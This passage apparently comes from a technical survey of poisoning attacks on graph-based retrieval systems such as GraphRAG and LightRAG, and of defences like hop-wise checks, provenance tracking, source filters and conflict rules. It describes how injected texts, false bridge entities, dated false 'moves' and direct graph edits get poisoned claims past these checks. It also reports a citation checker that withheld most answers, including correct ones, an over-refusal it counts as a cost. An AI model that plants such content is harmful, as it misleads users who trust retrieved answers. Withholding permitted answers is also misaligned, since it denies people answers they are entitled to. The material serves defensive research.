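Noughabi and colleagues tested the defence on Microsoft GraphRAG and LightRAG, with questions from MuSiQue and HotpotQA and GPT-4o-mini as the model. Their attack follows GragPoison on a smaller scale, with four texts for each target where GragPoison uses eight by default. One text denies the true relation and gives a false one with a reason, and the other three support the false entity. The graphs had 9,708 to 15,360 entities, several times as many as the MuSiQue graph in the original GragPoison tests, but were still sparse, with fewer relations than entities.

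For each combination of system and dataset, the evaluation used 300 questions that the system had answered correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it, so the undefended system's score on them was zero. HoG-GRAG flagged 212 to 248 of each 300 (71% to 83%) and recovered the correct answer on 130 to 202 (43% to 67%). The published recovery rates are higher, at about 61% to 85%, because they appear to count only the flagged questions. The hop-wise check was a large improvement over defenses based on rewording or the model's own knowledge, which each left the ASR above 90% on both datasets, but it still failed to recover the correct answer on 33% to 57% of the questions.

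Some failures occurred after a correct alarm. For a question about when a cricket ground opened, the last hop produced both 1857, the correct year, and 1860. The two had equal scores, and the arbitrary tie-break selected 1860. In another case, the first hop was to identify a Canadian-American actor born on a particular date. The model found no answer in either the retrieved evidence or the full graph, and there was no earlier hop to return to.

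The evaluation probably favours questions that are easy to split. Noughabi and colleagues selected only questions with sub-questions available in BREAK, a dataset of question decompositions. An employee's vaguely worded question might be harder to split, and a wrong split would mean checking the wrong facts.

The check also adds work to every question, even when there is no attack. After splitting a three-hop question, the system has to answer three sub-questions before it writes the final answer. A repair can require more graph searches and model calls.

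A clean graph can also give two answers at one hop. Orrin Works may have two offices, or it may really have moved, in which case its old and new addresses would trigger the same alarm as GragPoison's invented move. HoG-GRAG tells the model to ignore denials when it lists answers, which weakens true corrections as well as false ones. Such cases should be more common in a dense company graph than in the sparse graphs used in these tests. A hop can also be empty because of an ordinary extraction error, and searching the full graph may then improve the answer.

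### False chains without a contradiction

HoG-GRAG can detect a conflict only if the system retrieves both conflicting answers. In one HotpotQA example, the system had to find the conference in which basketball player Ron Baxter's former team competes. The first hop correctly found the University of Texas team. At the second hop, the retrieved evidence contained only the attacker's answer, the Mid-American Conference, and not the correct one, the Big 12. Each hop had only one answer, so the check found no conflict.

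In these tests, the retriever took only the top five entities and top five relations. If an attacker adds enough supporting relations to push the true relation out of the selection, the contradiction is removed too. The tactic that raises GragPoison's ranking could therefore also help it avoid this check.

A false bridge entity can have the same effect. Another question was which stadium hosted a bowl game that Nevada won under coach Jeff Tisdel. The attack changed the game from the 1996 Las Vegas Bowl to the Rose Bowl, so the second hop returned a stadium for the wrong game. The final answer was wrong even though each sub-question had a single answer of the right type.

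Attackers who edit documents can produce such chains without having to outrank other documents. Once someone has changed Dunmere to Calder Bay in the only supplier directory, every hop has only one answer. If the edit deletes the address instead, the check would detect the gap, but the full graph would contain nothing to fill it.

A second source helps only if it is independent. In a hybrid pipeline, a passage and a graph relation may both place Orrin Works in Calder Bay because the same false document supplied them. Counting them as two sources would make the false claim look corroborated. Choudhary and colleagues note that no defence of this kind can settle an even split between true and false evidence without an external source of truth. For public facts, a checker might consult Wikipedia, but Liang and colleagues point out that private, specialised collections often have no such reference.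 The company would need a separately maintained record, such as an authoritative table of supplier addresses, or someone would have to telephone Orrin Works to confirm its location.

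## Controlling which sources enter and which nodes are returned

Even if a company can't tell from its documents where Orrin Works is based, it may know who wrote each document. It can use that information to decide what enters the index, what the search returns and how much weight the model gives each result, without having to recognise false text. These decisions depend on provenance, the record of which source a piece of evidence came from.

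### Carrying the source through the index

Provenance is easier to track for passages than for entity descriptions. Each passage comes from a single document and can keep that document's identifier, but a language model may combine several documents in one entity description. For example, if the supplier directory and a false passage both mention Orrin Works, the model may write, "Orrin Works, a pump maker formerly in Dunmere, is based in Calder Bay." The system can store both document identifiers beside the sentence, but it can't tell from them which document supplied "Calder Bay" or "formerly". If the company later deletes the false passage, it therefore can't remove only the words that came from it, and a model has to rewrite the description from the remaining source. The same applies to a relation whose description draws on several passages.

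Community summaries combine many descriptions. If 1% of a company's documents come from unapproved sources and a summary draws on 100 documents at random, the chance that at least one is unapproved is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Rejecting any summary with an unapproved source would therefore discard most summaries, while requiring only one approved source would admit nearly all the poisoned content.

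One solution is not to merge. El Amrani and Galárraga (2026), in *GraphRAGProv*, store each occurrence of a statement separately and link it to the exact source text. A database query computes the answer, together with a polynomial that records how the statements combined. Multiplication joins statements that the answer needs together, and addition joins alternatives. In the Kestrel example, let *a* be the product sheet's statement about the maker, *b* the directory's statement that Orrin Works is in Dunmere, *b*′ the same statement from an invoice, and *c* the local guide's statement about the river. A false passage contributes *f* and *g*, which place the company in Calder Bay and the town on the Lune. The two answers then have the polynomials

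$$\text{River Ash}:\;a\,(b+b')\,c\qquad\qquad\text{River Lune}:\;a\,f\,g$$

Setting a source's statements to zero shows which answers depend on it. The River Ash still has the support *ab*′*c* when the directory is removed this way, but the River Lune has no support once the false passage is removed.

El Amrani and Galárraga's demonstration covers 400 cases from two multi-hop benchmarks and shows extraction and query errors even when the final answer is correct. The polynomial doesn't reveal which documents are false, so someone still has to decide which sources to set to zero. *From Extraction to Governed Memory* (2026) proposes recording that decision too, so that any claim can be traced to the subject's owner and the decision that admitted it. For example, the purchasing department might own supplier addresses, and a wiki page that gave a new address for Orrin Works would need its approval.

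### Telling the model which sources to doubt

A weaker control labels questionable text but leaves it in the index. When Liang and colleagues added credibility labels to the documents, GragPoison's ASR on MuSiQue fell from 89.2% to 45.7%. Yingyan He's thesis, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge*, explains that the system still retrieves labelled poison and the model may still rely on it.

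The test also favoured the defender, because the experimenters had labelled the poisoned sources as questionable. A real company wouldn't know which sources were poisoned. If its labels identified the poison behind 60% of attacks and missed it in the rest, the overall ASR would be roughly 0.6 × 45.7% + 0.4 × 89.2%, or 63%. Labels that wrongly marked genuine documents as questionable could also cause the model to give true evidence less weight.

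### Authorisation at each hop

Access control excludes material instead of labelling it. Thornton added the vector database's access check to the graph expansion as well. Each item *x* has a department *t*ₓ and a sensitivity level ℓₓ, from public through internal and confidential to restricted. For a user *u*, an item is authorised when

$$t_x=t_u\quad\text{and}\quad \ell_x\le\ell_u$$

Applying this rule at every hop reduced the share of questions with unauthorised content to zero on all three collections. It also stopped every variant of the attacks that tried to steer the expansion, and added negligible delay. The drop to zero is unsurprising, because the check enforces the same rule that the experiment used to count leaks. But it shows that the leakage came from a missing check in one place, so a company can add that check without redesigning the system.

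The check doesn't establish whether a passage is true. If a colleague in the same department writes that Orrin Works is based in Calder Bay, the passage gets through because the employee who asks about the Kestrel pump is entitled to read it. Thornton's injected passages would pass for the same reason.

Authorisation helps when the poison comes from a department whose documents the user can't read. Even then, a false relation might reach the prompt attached to a shared entity. Thornton treats entities that belong to no department as neutral rather than as leaks, but the prompt shows each entity with its top three relations. If one of those relations came from another department's false passage, the leakage measure would not detect it.

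The check also depends on the labels. Thornton assumes that the system assigns them when a document arrives and that the uploader can't choose them. The check still prevented all measured leakage when up to 5% of labels were wrong at random, but an attacker who could forge labels would choose ones that let poisoned content through.

### Three defences in eight combinations

The thesis tests source control alongside two other defences. It runs LightRAG with every combination of the three on an index that contains shared-relation poison for 72 of the 150 questions about building regulations.

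A source filter ranks candidate passages before the model reads them. It gives each passage a score that combines similarity to the question with a trust term and an outlier term, using fixed weights *w*:

$$\text{score}=w_1\times\text{similarity}+w_2\times\text{trust}-w_3\times\text{outlier}$$

The trust term checks each passage against a manifest, a list of approved documents. A passage gains one point if its document is on the list and another if the document's hash, a fingerprint of its contents, matches the listed one. It loses a point if the system can't trace it to the manifest. Approved passages therefore score 2 and injected ones −1. The outlier term penalises near-duplicates and passages that rank high in one kind of search but not in the others.

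A graph check compares numerical relations with 145 entries taken from the official guidance and deletes relations that contradict those entries. After the model answers, a citation check uses a smaller model to compare each sentence with the evidence it cites. If the evidence doesn't support a sentence, or if any of it contradicts the sentence, the system withholds the answer and tells the user to consult the original document.

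The table gives the results in per cent. In the accuracy columns, a refusal counts as a wrong answer.

| Defences | ASR | Refusal rate, poisoned questions | Accuracy, poisoned questions | Accuracy, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7 | 0.0 | 42.1 | 89.7 |
| Source filter | 2.3 | 0.0 | 85.6 | 92.3 |
| Graph check | 16.7 | 0.0 | 44.9 | 87.2 |
| Citation check | 4.6 | 72.2 | 4.6 | 15.4 |
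| Source filter, graph check | 1.9 | 0.9 | 84.3 | 91.0 |
| Source filter, citation check | 0.0 | 76.9 | 19.4 | 32.1 |
| Graph check, citation check | 4.6 | 68.5 | 6.9 | 17.9 |
| All three | 0.0 | 79.6 | 16.7 | 23.1 |

(The 23.1% comes from subtracting the graph check's reported effect, 9.0 points, from the accuracy of the other two defences together.)

He had registered a target in advance. The ASR had to be at most half the undefended rate and no more than 10%, so the limit was 7.9%. Six of the seven defended combinations met it. The four with the citation check did so by refusing 69% to 80% of poisoned questions, and they lost 58 to 74 points of accuracy on the other questions. With all three defences, the ASR was zero, but the system answered fewer than half as many poisoned questions correctly as with no defence.

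In this run, the citation check found no contradictions, and every refusal came from a failure to confirm a sentence. LightRAG cites whole files, so the checker compared each sentence with many unrelated passages and rejected almost everything that the text didn't state literally. Checking individual passages might reduce refusals. This test provides little evidence of how well the citation check would detect poison.

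A better checker would still measure whether passages support an answer, not whether the answer is true. Without the source filter, 115 wrong answers passed the check, and 110 of them cited an injected passage. The checker's average confidence was higher for those answers (0.74) than for correct ones (0.64). This is expected because a passage that places Orrin Works in Calder Bay fully supports an answer that places it there.

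The graph check made no measurable difference. Its table covered only about half of the questions, and the poisoned text misstated which cases a requirement applied to, which can't be checked against a table of numbers. The check also deleted relations but left the passages in place, so the false text still reached the model. In the Kestrel example, checking against a table that lists Dunmere as the home of Orrin Works would catch a relation placing the company in Calder Bay, but might miss a claim that the company's pump division operates from there.

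The benefits of the defences did not add up when they were combined. On its own, the source filter raised accuracy on poisoned questions by 43.5 points, but it added only 14.8 points when the citation check was already on. Adding the citation check to the source filter lowered accuracy by 66.2 points, because the system then withheld answers that the filter had already made correct.

### What the source filter cost and what it missed

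On a clean index, the source filter left accuracy unchanged. The maximum acceptable loss was 5 points and the confidence bound was a loss of 4.64, so the filter passed narrowly. This result is partly due to the design, because every document in the clean index was on the manifest, so all passages had the same trust score and the trust term could not change their order. The outlier term was more dangerous, and accuracy fell by 32 points in a variant that compared the passages with a different graph search.

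The source filter worked very well on passages. In one run, the search found about 55 injected passages for each poisoned question, but none of the 2,876 passages that reached the model came from an injected document. With only this filter on, five answers in the main test still gave the attacker's value, though none of them cited an injected passage. In full prompts captured later for two questions where this had happened, the false claim always appeared in the entity or relation descriptions and never in the passages. LightRAG had written those descriptions from the poisoned documents during indexing without recording their sources, so the filter could not check them.

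A genuine amendment reached the model the same way. To test this, He added an official 2026 amendment to the index and wrote 20 questions that depended on it. The system answered 3 correctly without the amendment, 16 when it was indexed and listed on the manifest, and 17 when it was indexed but not listed. The filter appeared not to reduce the number of correct answers, but only because it had failed to exclude the amendment's content. Of the 16 questions for which He could trace the amendment's wording, 14 had that wording in the graph descriptions.

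These results are a good reason to check documents before indexing, as He recommends, but the drawback would be greater than the main test suggests. While an amendment awaited approval, the system would have neither its passages nor its descriptions, and would probably do about as badly on those 20 questions as it did without the amendment. A company that often changes suppliers would face the same delay whenever an address changed.

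He also tested three attackers who knew about the defences, each adapted to a different one. None succeeded more often than the ordinary attack, but this is weak evidence of robustness. With all three defences on, the source filter removed every injected passage regardless of content, so the test couldn't show whether the adapted text would have got past the other two. The attacker adapted to the citation check also received no feedback for revising its text, and none of the three attackers was designed to exploit the graph descriptions. An attacker with a stolen password for an approved source might not need to adapt. The hash check would flag an edit to a registered document, but it would also flag legitimate edits, and the poisoned text would pass once somebody approved the new version.

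### Checking a relation before storing it

An approved document can still be wrong, so a system may also compare each new relation with what it already stores. The simplest test uses relations that should have only one value. If *F* is the list of such relations and *G* the stored triples, the system rejects a new triple (*h*, *r*, *t*) when

$$r\in F\quad\text{and}\quad (h,r,t')\in G\ \text{ for some } t'\ne t$$

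*When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026) applies this rule to the triples it proposes for filling gaps in a graph. It lists 15 Freebase relations, such as place of birth and capital, plus 10 keywords for similar relations, and compares each proposed triple with those collected so far. If "based in" were on the list, the rule would keep Calder Bay out of a graph that already contained Dunmere. But the rule keeps whichever value arrives first, so an attacker who got Calder Bay in before anyone indexed the directory would keep Dunmere out. The rule also can't reject a second river for Dunmere, because a town may stand on two.

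*When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* also counts the distinct Wikipedia articles that mention both ends of a proposed triple in one passage, but it doesn't check for near-copies. In a company's document store, an attacker could inflate a count like this by placing the same claim in several documents with different names.

A system can learn the list from the graph instead. *Less but Sufficient* (2026) treats a relation as single-valued if at least 99% of its subjects have only one object. It also takes random walks through the graph and counts which relation usually joins the two ends of a given path. If the graph has no such relation, it represents relations as vectors and compares a claim with the sum of the vectors along another path between the same entities. This lets it reject a claim that someone is the parent of their own grandparent, even if the graph has no "grandparent" relation.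 In a graph of 2,000 companies, giving just 21 a second address would push "based in" below the 99% threshold and switch off its rule. An attacker could add those addresses before the system learned its rules, and ordinary companies with two offices might also disable the rule.

Conflicts are also often harmless. *FactNet* (2026), a large multilingual knowledge graph, includes an audit of 500 links that software had flagged as conflicts. Of these, 74.2% were genuine inconsistencies and 18.6% were differences in precision, such as a year versus a full date. A system that rejected every flagged conflict would be wrong about a quarter of the time, and even a genuine conflict doesn't show which value is false.

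*MemGraphRAG* (2026) uses a language model to sort conflicts between values into types. Two values conflict outright if they can't both be true, while a town and its county are compatible because the county contains the town. For facts that change, such as a current location, the values conflict only if their dates overlap. If the dates are missing, the model marks the conflict as suspected and requests the dates.

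The rule about dates is necessary for honest updates, but it also helps attacks that present a false fact as newer. An attacker using GragPoison might claim that Orrin Works left Dunmere in 2025 and has been in Calder Bay since. The two periods don't overlap, so under this rule there is no conflict to investigate. The system would need evidence from a source the attacker doesn't control that the move happened.

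*Epistemic Typing as a PostgreSQL Table Access Method* (2026) describes a database that gives each fact one slot and compares any new value with the current one by the kind of evidence behind it. A measured value outranks a derived one, which outranks an inferred one. The database considers how specific a value is, and then its stated confidence, only when the kinds are equal, so an attacker can't replace a value backed by a stronger kind of evidence just by claiming high confidence. It also rejects a derived value that names no source, or whose source isn't in a register.

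If somebody had telephoned Orrin Works and entered the address with the type "measured", a relation extracted from a wiki page could not replace it. But the register check doesn't apply to values that already have that type, so the type must be protected, and the person or program that writes the entry must not be free to choose it.

### Finding changes to the stored graph

Checks on documents don't help if an attacker writes directly to the database. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues found that keeping old copies of a graph exposes some of these changes. If an earlier copy has no record of a function that supposedly cleans users' input, its appearance in a later copy is good evidence of tampering. Changes to existing records are harder to catch. When an attacker edited a record to say that developers had fixed a security flaw, the models trusted it in 96.6% to 100% of trials, even when given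 the copies from before and after the change. A real repair would have produced the same difference between the copies.

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues also recommend logging every write with its time, session and authenticated user, then comparing each write with changes elsewhere. A genuine repair leaves traces in the source code, whereas their attacker changed only the graph. For the Kestrel question, the equivalent test would check whether any document supports the new address for Orrin Works. This would expose an attacker who wrote only to the graph, but not one who had also planted a document.
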